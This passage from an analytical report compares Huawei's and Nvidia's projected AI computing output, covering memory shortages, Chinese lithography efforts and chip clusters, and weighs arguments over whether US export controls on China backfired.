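| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Epoch AI rounds these to 4, 7 and 25. The two parts multiply, so even if Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still produce only about 15% as much computing power.

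The number of Huawei chips is less certain, because the estimate for smuggled memory is close to guesswork. But even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The total of 1.5 million chips also matches the shipments Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. This is possible because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, but a delay to that chip would leave Huawei short.

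H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance. They leave out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality. Faults in CANN, Huawei's software, probably make the company's real computing output lower than this measure suggests. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's engineers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% its specifications suggest. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its share would be about 3%.

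Huawei's chip compares better with Nvidia's once price is included. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but both chips can read the same amount of data from memory per dollar. Some AI work depends mostly on reading data, so if Huawei had chips to sell, a customer doing that work might not lose much by buying them.

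The comparison also covers only one company from each country. McGuire estimates that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add about 12% to Huawei's 2025 output in his high scenario, while Google's chips would add about 34% to Nvidia's. Including other chipmakers would therefore probably make China's share smaller.

### Why Huawei is short of memory

High-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through each DRAM die, fills them with metal, and grinds the silicon down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then stacks eight or more dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. A packaging company places the stack next to the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect the two. As with Huawei's folded chips, one bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so each added layer increases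 the share of stacks that fail.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is good at ordinary DRAM and has about 10% of the world market by revenue. It is much weaker at HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from late October that the company expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader.

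If those yields are for eight-layer stacks and all the losses come from independent faults in single layers, SK Hynix loses about one layer in 23 and CXMT about one in six. So the gap between them may be smaller at each step than in the final yields, but CXMT still has to throw away most of its stacks. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had described CXMT as already making HBM3E in small quantities in August. The two reports may not conflict, because CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers before October, which would have required some production.

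CXMT is expanding quickly, but too late to help much in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put CXMT at 5,000 HBM wafers started a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month a year later. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between roughly August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT expanded steadily, it started only about 100,000 wafers in those months, compared with 360,000 in a year at the higher rate.

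Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM made by XMC, a much smaller Chinese company. After yield losses, that is enough for about 240,000 chips with four stacks and 96 gigabytes each, or about 23 million gigabytes in total. This supply is replacing the 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled by the end of 2024, which held about 208 million gigabytes, nine times as much.

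Even 240,000 could be too many. The 950DT needs memory at least as fast as HBM3, so CXMT's slow HBM3E would be good enough. But if Huawei is waiting for HBM3E specifically, production starting in November or December will put very little of it into chips by the end of the year.

The shortage is also raising prices. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

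### What slower memory is good for

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs. Their memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the type used in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.2 for the older 910C and 4 for the 950DT.

Memory speed matters less when a language model reads a question than when it writes the answer. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the words of the question together, so the chip can read each part of the model from memory once and use it for many words. In the second, called decode, the model writes one word at a time, and the chip has to read through the model again for every word.

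Suppose a model takes up 80 gigabytes and a chip must read all of it to write each word. The 950PR needs 80/1,600 of a second, or 0.05 seconds, for each reading, so it can write at most 20 words a second for a single user. The 950DT needs 0.02 seconds and can write at most 50. Both chips can process a 1,000-word question in one reading, however, so their speed at that stage depends mainly on the processor, which is the same in both. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

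The 950PR is therefore a specialised chip, and customers still need other chips for decode and training. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips with slow memory, so Huawei seems to see the 950PR as a stopgap.

### How the limit moves by 2028

Once the foreign stockpile runs out, Huawei's output will depend much more on CXMT. Epoch AI models what would happen if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, with no smuggling and no 950PR. Nvidia's lead is then

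lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The total for 2026 is much larger than the earlier 25 because it counts only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

In 2026, Huawei's gap with Nvidia comes almost entirely from memory. By 2028, CXMT should be starting about 100,000 HBM wafers a month with better yields, which would shrink the memory gap to less than a sixth of what it was. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte of memory would more than triple. Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to around a million, and would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

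The second number reflects more than the quality of the chips, because a company can raise computing power per gigabyte simply by putting less memory in each chip. Nvidia is considering this for its Rubin Ultra chip because memory is scarce for everyone. It had planned about 1,000 gigabytes per chip, and Epoch AI now assumes 256. If Nvidia went back to 1,000, its advantage per gigabyte would fall to a little over 2 times, and it would make fewer chips from the same memory. Its total lead would then be roughly 25 times. Epoch AI's own range allows for a gap almost that small, but no smaller than 20 times.

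Huawei could also give each chip less memory and more processing power. It would then need more silicon from SMIC, so the shortage might move from memory to processors.

Most of the growth in Nvidia's lead does come from better chips, however. This table gives their speed on 4-bit numbers, in thousands of trillions of operations a second:

| Huawei chip | Due | Speed | Nvidia chip | Due | Speed |
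|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 2 | B300 | On sale | 13.5 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 4 | Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | Rubin Ultra | 2028 | about 38 |

In most of 2027 Huawei's best chip will be the 950 and Nvidia's will be Rubin, a gap of 17.5 times. The 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, so Huawei will be about four years behind.

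Huawei plans to double the speed of its Ascend chips twice by 2028, but little of that gain can come from better transistors. SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the process expected for the 970 is only about 20% denser. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, which brings back the yield problem that made Huawei shrink its dies. Nvidia can also use bigger packages, and its transistors are about twice as dense. Its Feynman generation should arrive in 2028 with stacked logic, before Huawei's first folded Ascend.

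Epoch AI tried two scenarios that are very generous to Huawei. In the first, Huawei spends over $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, and reaches about 11% of Nvidia's output. In the second, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

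### Lithography: one prototype, five machines

Memory currently limits how many chips Huawei can make. SMIC's lithography also limits how good those chips can be, because with only DUV machines it is unlikely to get past roughly a 5-nanometre process this decade.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. A Reuters investigation from December 2025, carried by StratNews Global as *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, describes a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using some parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light. According to the article's opening, it can make advanced chips, but Reuters's sources said it had not yet made a working chip.

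The prototype lithography machine had still not produced working chips as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese government wants it to do so by 2028, though James reports that 2030 is seen as more realistic.

Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors to focus the light, because air and glass lenses absorb EUV. Western suppliers make those mirrors, and the Chinese team is having trouble matching them. The machine also has to position wafers to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day, for years. A prototype that prints one good chip would prove that the optics work, but a foundry also needs to know how many wafers an hour the machine can process and how often it breaks down.

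In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup working on a separate project, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The news caused more excitement than it deserved. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype's performance is far below what a factory needs. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the US and its allies that the restrictions are pointless.

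China is further along with immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for multipatterning. They put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reported in July that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass production, but this means only about five machines this year and 20 in 2027. Chinese chipmakers imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, and ASML makes about 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing, and Potkin's source said they were far from matching ASML's.

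Forecasts of when China will have these machines in volume vary a lot, partly because people mean different things by having one:

| Forecaster | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" by 2030 |
| The bank UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before the late 2030s |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |

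TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports UBS's view that China is about where ASML was in 2004. The other two rows come from Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). They point out that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines from 2006, when it shipped the first ones, until 2019, when chipmakers began using them for commercial production. If China also takes 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it will have commercial machines in about 2038. Even if Patel is right about 2030, China could still be many years from making EUV chips in quantity.

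Low and colleagues start from ASML's history and adjust for China's circumstances. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked, can hire people who built it and has a government willing to pay. But it could also be slower, because it has to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers as well. Because the forecast is based on only one company's history, nobody can be very confident about the date.

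ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, recently put China's advanced chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind because it has no EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so by this estimate the gap has not narrowed in two years. Fouquet has an interest here, since ASML wants to keep selling its older machines to China. ASML also accepts that cutting China off too far could push Chinese companies to invest more in their own machines. Meanwhile, ASML is increasing its EUV deliveries, from 44 machines in 2025 to an expected 65 or so in 2026.

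The EUV project supports Xu's claim about motive. Reuters' sources described it as part of a six-year effort, which would have begun at about the time the Dutch export licence lapsed. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Thousands of engineers would probably not be trying to copy an ASML machine if SMIC could have bought one, but so far they have not produced anything SMIC can use.

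### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Stan notes that Huawei argues it can rival Nvidia this way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems.

Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack. Using the chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, the two compare like this on 16-bit numbers:

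| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 289,000 | 162,000 | 1.8 times |
| Power drawn by the chips | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts | 3.7 times |
| Speed of each chip's link | 400 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second | 0.4 times |

Huawei's system is faster, but it needs over five times as many chips and about twice as much electricity for the same work. The network and cooling use additional power. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this waste more easily than a shortage of chips.

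The links between Huawei's chips are better than the last row suggests. In Nvidia's system, a chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack, but only 100 to a chip in another rack. In Huawei's, any of the 384 chips can exchange data with any other at 400 gigabytes a second. A job that needs about 300 chips to communicate constantly might therefore run into fewer delays on Huawei's system.

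This advantage is harder to keep at a larger scale. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in eight pods of 1,024, each made up of racks of 64. Two chips in the same rack have a short, fast connection, while two in different pods communicate over a longer route shared with many others. Huawei advertises about 1,000 gigabytes a second per chip in each direction, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Congestion may then slow the data down, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show by how much.

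Mixture-of-experts AI models suit this design. Each contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. Engineers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips then send each other many very short messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. If Huawei's software keeps most of this traffic between neighbouring chips, a SuperPoD could perform considerably better than one would expect from its individual chips.

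Systems with more chips also fail more often. Suppose each chip, with its cables and connections, fails an average of once every five years. A system of 72 chips would have a failure about every 25 days, one of 384 every five days, and one of 8,192 every five hours. The real rates are probably different, but failures would still rise with the number of chips. Engineers can keep spare chips and save their progress often, but both use up computing power. Huawei's long-distance links also need many optical parts, which can fail too. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks.

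Linking chips doesn't add computing power, either. In 4-bit calculations, a SuperPoD of 8,192 Ascend 950s matches about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 racks. The chips for every SuperPoD also have to come out of the same 1.5 million a year. McGuire calculates that even with very high production, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. Those counts overstate the gap, since one SuperPoD does the work of many racks, but 600 SuperPoDs would still equal only about 10,000 racks of B300s.

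### Why other forecasts differ

McGuire made a similar forecast in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with a median scenario and a high one. For 2026, his numbers and Epoch AI's are:

| Forecast | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 6.75 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
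| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | just under 4% |

McGuire used the highest published estimates of Huawei's production for his median case and doubled them for his high case. Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei's memory would allow it to make. It expects Huawei to make fewer chips than in McGuire's high case, but it also expects Nvidia to make fewer, which is one reason the two results are close. McGuire compared chips by total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, and gave no extra credit for supporting shorter number formats.

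The two projections agree on the direction. McGuire's high case falls to 2% in 2027, and Epoch AI's version with only Chinese HBM stays around 1% until 2028. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be, because both rely on the companies' published roadmaps and on SemiAnalysis data. McGuire was also arguing against selling China the H200, but his high case doubles the best public estimates, which makes it hard to accuse him of hiding Huawei's strength.

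Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, were more positive. They found Huawei's 910C only three times slower than Nvidia's B200 and wrote that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. Their view was more positive partly because they compared single chips, which leaves out Nvidia's much larger production, and because they used 16-bit numbers. Nvidia has since gained much more than Huawei from using shorter numbers. Blablová and Rahman also thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory speed within a generation, but that hasn't happened. Huawei's 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's B300 reads 8 and its Rubin reads 22.

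Their starting date matters even more. They began in 2018, when Western chips were about ten times faster than Chinese ones. Starting a year later with their own figures gives a very different trend (in trillions of 16-bit operations a second):

| Year | Huawei's best chip | Nvidia's best chip | Nvidia's speed relative to Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ascend 910A: 256 | V100: 125 | 0.5 times |
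| 2020 | Ascend 910A: 256 | A100: 312 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | Ascend 910B: 376 | H100: 989 | 2.6 times |
| 2024 | Ascend 910C: 752 | B200: 2,250 | 3 times |

Huawei caught up with Nvidia with one chip, the 910A, which TSMC made, and fell behind again after the US cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The restrictions may not be the only reason, since Nvidia's V100 was already two years old in 2019 and the AI boom later gave Nvidia far more money to spend. The 910A also had little software to run on it, so its speed in the table overstates how useful it was.

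The Chinese startup Biren had a similar experience. In 2022 it announced the BR100, a chip with a speed of 1,024 on the same measure, slightly ahead of the H100. Customers never got to buy it, because US restrictions kept Biren from getting the wafers it needed from TSMC. Chinese engineers could evidently design chips as fast as Nvidia's, at least on paper, when they could rely on a Taiwanese foundry to make them.

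## How the claim is used in the dispute over export policy

American opponents of the export controls took up Xu's remark within days. Tom's Hardware ran its report under the question "Was Jensen right all along?", referring to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026), a short notice from 4 June, reports that WebProNews cited the think tank's research in a story about the thanks. On 10 June, ITIF's president, Castro (2026), wrote in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Huawei executives had "openly acknowledged" the role of US policy in the company's rise, and argued against tightening the controls.

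The argument against the export controls requires both that they changed what Chinese companies did and that they left the US worse off than it would have been without them. Xu's words support the first claim, but he has no special knowledge of the second.

### The case that the controls backfired

Huang argues that the US gains influence when people around the world use its technology. A company that buys Nvidia's chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, which makes it likely to buy from Nvidia again. If Washington stops the sale, the company's money and its engineers' work go to a rival such as Huawei, which may later compete with Nvidia in other countries.

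Castro adds that uncertainty can do as much damage as a ban. A company won't build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next administration may block, so it looks for a supplier it can count on. The argument is persuasive, but it also weakens the case for relaxing the controls, because Chinese companies would still have reason to expect another reversal.

Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but says that delay isn't the same as strategic success. He also says that much of China's computing power sits unused. Some of it may be idle because it is old or in the wrong place, but buyers paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, which they would hardly have done if they could have used the idle capacity instead.

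ITIF's longer report, *Backfire*, focuses on Huawei and its American suppliers. Its best example of a new competitor is HarmonyOS, the operating system Huawei released in August 2019, three months after the Entity List cut it off from Google. HarmonyOS now runs on more than a billion devices. Microsoft's licence to supply Windows for Huawei laptops expired in March 2025, and Huawei has been moving its laptops to HarmonyOS too. An operating system doesn't need a foundry, so Huawei could replace Google's software much more completely than it could replace TSMC's chips.

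### Testing the $33 billion estimate

ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024. It assumes that they received 33% of Huawei's operating costs before the restrictions and 15% afterwards. In its simplest form, the calculation is

lost sales = Huawei's operating costs × (33% − 15%)

The 15% is a guess, because the US government doesn't publish what suppliers shipped under their licences. ITIF says anecdotal evidence points to 5–10%, but it chose a higher figure to be cautious.

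ITIF's statement that American suppliers accounted for 33% of Huawei's expenses is misleading. ITIF bases the figure partly on Huawei's statement that it spent $11 billion on American suppliers in 2018, which ITIF calls over 36% of that year's operating costs. That would put the costs at about $30 billion. But Huawei took in about $105 billion that year and made an operating profit of around $11 billion, so it must have spent about $95 billion in total. The $30 billion matches its spending on research, sales and administration, which excludes the cost of making its products, where most of the chips it bought would appear. American suppliers therefore received about 12% of Huawei's total spending.

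The mistake doesn't make the $33 billion meaningless, because ITIF seems to use the same narrow cost figure throughout. But it wrongly ties hypothetical chip purchases to costs that include research. When Huawei hired more engineers to redesign its circuit boards, its research costs rose, which also raised the estimate of how many American parts it would have bought.

Working backwards, $33 billion implies costs of about $46 billion a year, and American sales without restrictions of about $15 billion a year. These rough calculations show how much depends on the assumptions:

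| Assumption | Lost sales, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| American share falls from 33% to 15% (ITIF) | $33 billion |
| American share falls from 33% to 10% | $42 billion |
| American share falls from 33% to 5% | $51 billion |
| Sales would have stayed at $11 billion a year, and fell as far as ITIF assumes | about $17 billion |

ITIF also ran a version in which Huawei was already planning to drop American suppliers by 2027. This is a sensible check, since sales that Huawei was going to end anyway aren't a cost of the controls. Another version, in which Huawei grew as fast as the average of Alphabet, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Microsoft, is less convincing because Alphabet and Microsoft were growing quickly in businesses where Huawei is small.

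None of these figures is a net loss to the US. Huawei put its own Kirin chips in its best phones, and when its worldwide share of phone sales fell from 20% to almost nothing, many customers bought phones with Qualcomm chips instead. Still, new customers probably didn't make up for everything. Macchiavelli, in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a written debate published by the think tank CSIS, says that American suppliers could not easily replace restricted Chinese customers. (Marco Macchiavelli is a finance professor and a co-author of the New York Fed study of suppliers.)

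The losses were also uneven. Huawei accounted for 13% of revenue at the memory maker Micron and at Qorvo, which makes radio chips, but 2–4% at Broadcom, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. Spread over four years, $33 billion is about $8 billion a year for all suppliers together, which is what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in a week in the quarter to October 2026.

### How lost sales could reduce research

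Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells one million or ten million. Suppose a new design costs $1 billion and the company expects to sell 11 million chips, each earning $100 before design costs. The project would bring in $1.1 billion, so it is worth doing. If a fifth of the buyers are in China and the US bans those sales, the project would bring in only $880 million, and the company would drop it. Customers in other countries would also lose the new chip. Lost sales also leave less money for research at companies that fund it from profits.

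The fifth is realistic. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, report that Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. They call the controls a tax on research and cite a Federal Reserve finding that chip controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion.

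Yet the research budgets of the affected companies didn't fall. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at the 30 companies in a leading chip-industry share index. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used their calls with investors to sort them into those affected by each round of controls and those not affected, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after:

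| Controls | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Controls on China, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation. But the second row doesn't mean that export controls encourage research. The companies that Washington restricted in 2022 largely sold AI chips and the tools to make them, and the AI boom began weeks later. Without the controls, their research budgets might have grown faster. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out. Given the study's findings, a large fall in research is very unlikely, but the boom could have hidden a smaller shortfall.

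ITIF's counterexample is Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines. When the US stopped it from supplying Huawei, Huawei bought from its Japanese rival, Advantest. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024, and its research spending grew by about half, while Teradyne's research spending fell after adjusting for inflation. Huawei's switch can't explain all of this, because Teradyne depended heavily on phone chips, which sold poorly in 2022 and 2023, and Advantest benefited from demand for AI chip testing. But the example shows how a control that only one country applies can shift business to a foreign competitor.

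Bloomfield and Gordon also consider an objection specific to AI chips, that losing Chinese orders doesn't hurt Nvidia's research because it can sell everything it makes to other buyers. They reply that a smaller future market still discourages research, because companies plan it years ahead and chips may no longer be in short supply by then.

The same reasoning applies to Huawei, which could also sell nearly every AI chip it made in 2026. If full order books protect Nvidia's research from the loss of China, then Nvidia's absence probably did little for Huawei's research that year. If research depends instead on the size of the future market, the controls discourage Nvidia and encourage Huawei. People on each side tend to apply the argument to only one of the two companies.

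### The case for keeping the controls

In the CSIS debate, Macchiavelli calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce China's dependence on the US and therefore American leverage. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that Macchiavelli is using the wrong measure, since a control can cost American companies money and still succeed if it sets Chinese competitors back further.

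They also object that critics overlook what would have happened without the controls. Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency through Made in China 2025, so the existence of a Chinese chip industry doesn't show that the controls created it. They think China would have advanced faster with American technology. Macchiavelli himself says there is little or no evidence on how much the controls sped up Chinese innovation.

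Girishankar and Borman write that Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips and moving them through several countries, which is slower and more expensive than ordering from Nvidia. They concede that delaying China is useful only if the US invests while it has the lead.

McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes the backfire argument and says that Huawei "is evidence that the controls are working". On those computing figures, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because SMIC can't get better machines. Even so, the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, partly out of fear of Huawei as a competitor. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's measure, that many chips would equal more than three times Huawei's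 expected output for the year.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the US is trying to protect a lead in AI models or in computing power. Castro points to Chinese models, and Bloomfield and Gordon put the best of them only a few months behind American ones. Lim (2025) cites a CSIS report's conclusion that a US lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with very aggressive controls. McGuire mostly compares computing power, where the gap is huge. Both sides can be right, since Chinese developers trained many of their models on Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. A small gap in models is therefore poor evidence that Huawei has replaced Nvidia.

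### Controls that leak

Bloomfield and Gordon think the US has ended up with "the worst of both worlds". Chinese companies stock up on equipment and rent advanced chips abroad when the controls are loose, and American companies lose sales when the controls are tight. Because the policy keeps changing, American companies can't plan for either.

An export control with gaps can also help China more than a strict one would, because the ban gives companies a reason to find substitutes while the gaps keep them supplied. For example, a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) kept Huawei supplied.

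Bloomfield and Gordon attribute the instability to a change in who funds research. In 1960 the US government paid for 65% of the country's research and development, so technology companies accepted Cold War export controls to stay on good terms with their largest funder. By 2024 the government paid for 19% and business for 75%. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia and Micron also went and lobbied for the right to sell in China.

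One proposal combines stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales, so that companies have less reason to fight the rules. Its proponents admit that this would give public money to some of the world's richest companies. Nvidia needs little help paying for research, but the credits make more sense for a supplier like Qorvo, which lost a customer worth 13% of its revenue.

The Soviet Union also got round Cold War export controls, through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. A US defence official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The article attributes the lead more to the Soviet economy's inability to make good use of the technology it did obtain. Chinese companies are much better at using such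 technology, so a leak today probably does the US more harm.

### What each speaker gains

Almost everyone in the dispute has a reason to believe their own side:

| Speaker | Claim | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, for Huawei | Pressure made China's chip industry grow | Washington may think controls are futile, and Chinese buyers and officials may keep backing Huawei |
| Huang, for Nvidia | Controls create competitors | Sales in China |
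| ITIF | Controls on Huawei backfired | Its supporters include corporations, and it predicted this result in 2020 |
| McGuire and Borman | Controls work | Both worked on the controls in government |

Huawei had an interest in saying that it was thriving under pressure, and would probably have said so whether or not it was true. Xu's statement is therefore weak evidence, though it may still be true.

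Xu probably meant his remarks mainly for a Chinese audience. He was speaking to Chinese journalists in a week when Huawei was promoting LogicFolding to other chipmakers. A company deciding whether to move its software to Ascend needs to believe that Huawei will still be improving its chips in five years, and Xu's statement that "the momentum is very good" is a message for such customers.

The boast could hurt Huawei in Washington. The company would benefit if the US let it order from TSMC again, but officials who worry about Huawei's progress are more likely to let Nvidia sell competing chips in China, as they did with the H200. Huawei can tolerate that risk while Beijing keeps most of those chips out.

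Huang's interest is simpler, since Nvidia would earn far more if the Chinese market reopened. The company warned in April 2025 that the ban on its H20 chip could cost it up to $5.5 billion in write-offs. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix. Whatever his motive, Huang's prediction that Chinese companies would build substitutes has partly come true.

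### Why Beijing wants the restrictions lifted

China's government keeps demanding the removal of the restrictions, which seems odd if they help China. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry called the US warning against using Ascend chips "unilateral bullying" (Zhong, 2025, *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed*). Xinhua reported that the ministry repeated its general opposition days after Xu's thanks, when a journalist asked about the new US guidance on foreign subsidiaries. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan in Congress to add three more controls to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

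One answer is that a policy can hurt now and help later. Suppose the restrictions reduce China's output by 10 units a year for five years, then raise it by 5 units a year because its own suppliers have improved. The gains would not make up for the losses until the end of year 15. A government could expect those gains and still prefer to avoid the losses, especially if it thinks the next few years will decide who leads in AI.

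The Commerce Ministry also has to speak for companies like ByteDance and DeepSeek, which want the best chips they can get, and for Huawei and Cambricon, which gain customers when Nvidia's chips are banned.

The best reply to the claim that sanctions helped China is that Beijing can protect its chipmakers without Washington's help. It can block Nvidia chips at customs, as it did in 2026. But it can't make ASML sell it an EUV machine or make TSMC accept Huawei's designs. If the US lifted all its export controls, China could avoid most of their harm by buying the machines and memory it lacks, and keep most of the protection by reserving much of its AI chip market for Chinese suppliers.

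McGuire offered another explanation for the import limits after Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, writing that China had almost certainly refused the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips approved. The H200 decision fits that explanation. But Beijing then left H200s waiting in Hong Kong whose combined computing power was roughly two-thirds of what Huawei was expected to produce all year. Bargaining may still be part of the reason, but a government that accepts such a large shortage for so long probably wants to protect its own suppliers.

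### Chips, machines, memory and one company

People often argue about "the controls" as if the US had to keep or drop them all. The backfire argument is much better for some than for others:

| What the US restricts | Sign of backfire | Sign that the control works | Backfire argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Chinese suppliers passed half the market | Chinese developers are short of computing power | Fairly strong |
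| Chipmaking machines | Naura and AMEC gained customers | SMIC has no EUV and poor yields on large chips | Weak for lithography, stronger for etching and cleaning |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT is starting to make HBM3E | Most of CXMT's output fails, which limits Huawei | Weak so far |
| Supplies to Huawei alone | HarmonyOS, and orders for Advantest | Huawei lost TSMC | Strong for software and replaceable parts, weak for advanced chips |

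Export controls are most likely to backfire when the buyer can find or develop a decent substitute within a few years. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's H200 can run some of its work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and its complaints help Huawei improve them. But China's EUV developers have no machine ready to sell to SMIC, so their work depends almost entirely on public money.

Controls on Huawei alone also leave other Chinese companies free to buy American goods, so American companies lose some sales while China still gets the technology. Honor, for example, could buy foreign chips as soon as Huawei sold the company. ITIF advises applying controls "jointly with allies, or not at all", and pairing bans on Huawei's network equipment with a few narrow controls on advanced technology. Girishankar and Borman also want allies to take part. Teradyne's troubles are therefore a better argument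 against the United States acting alone than against export controls in general.

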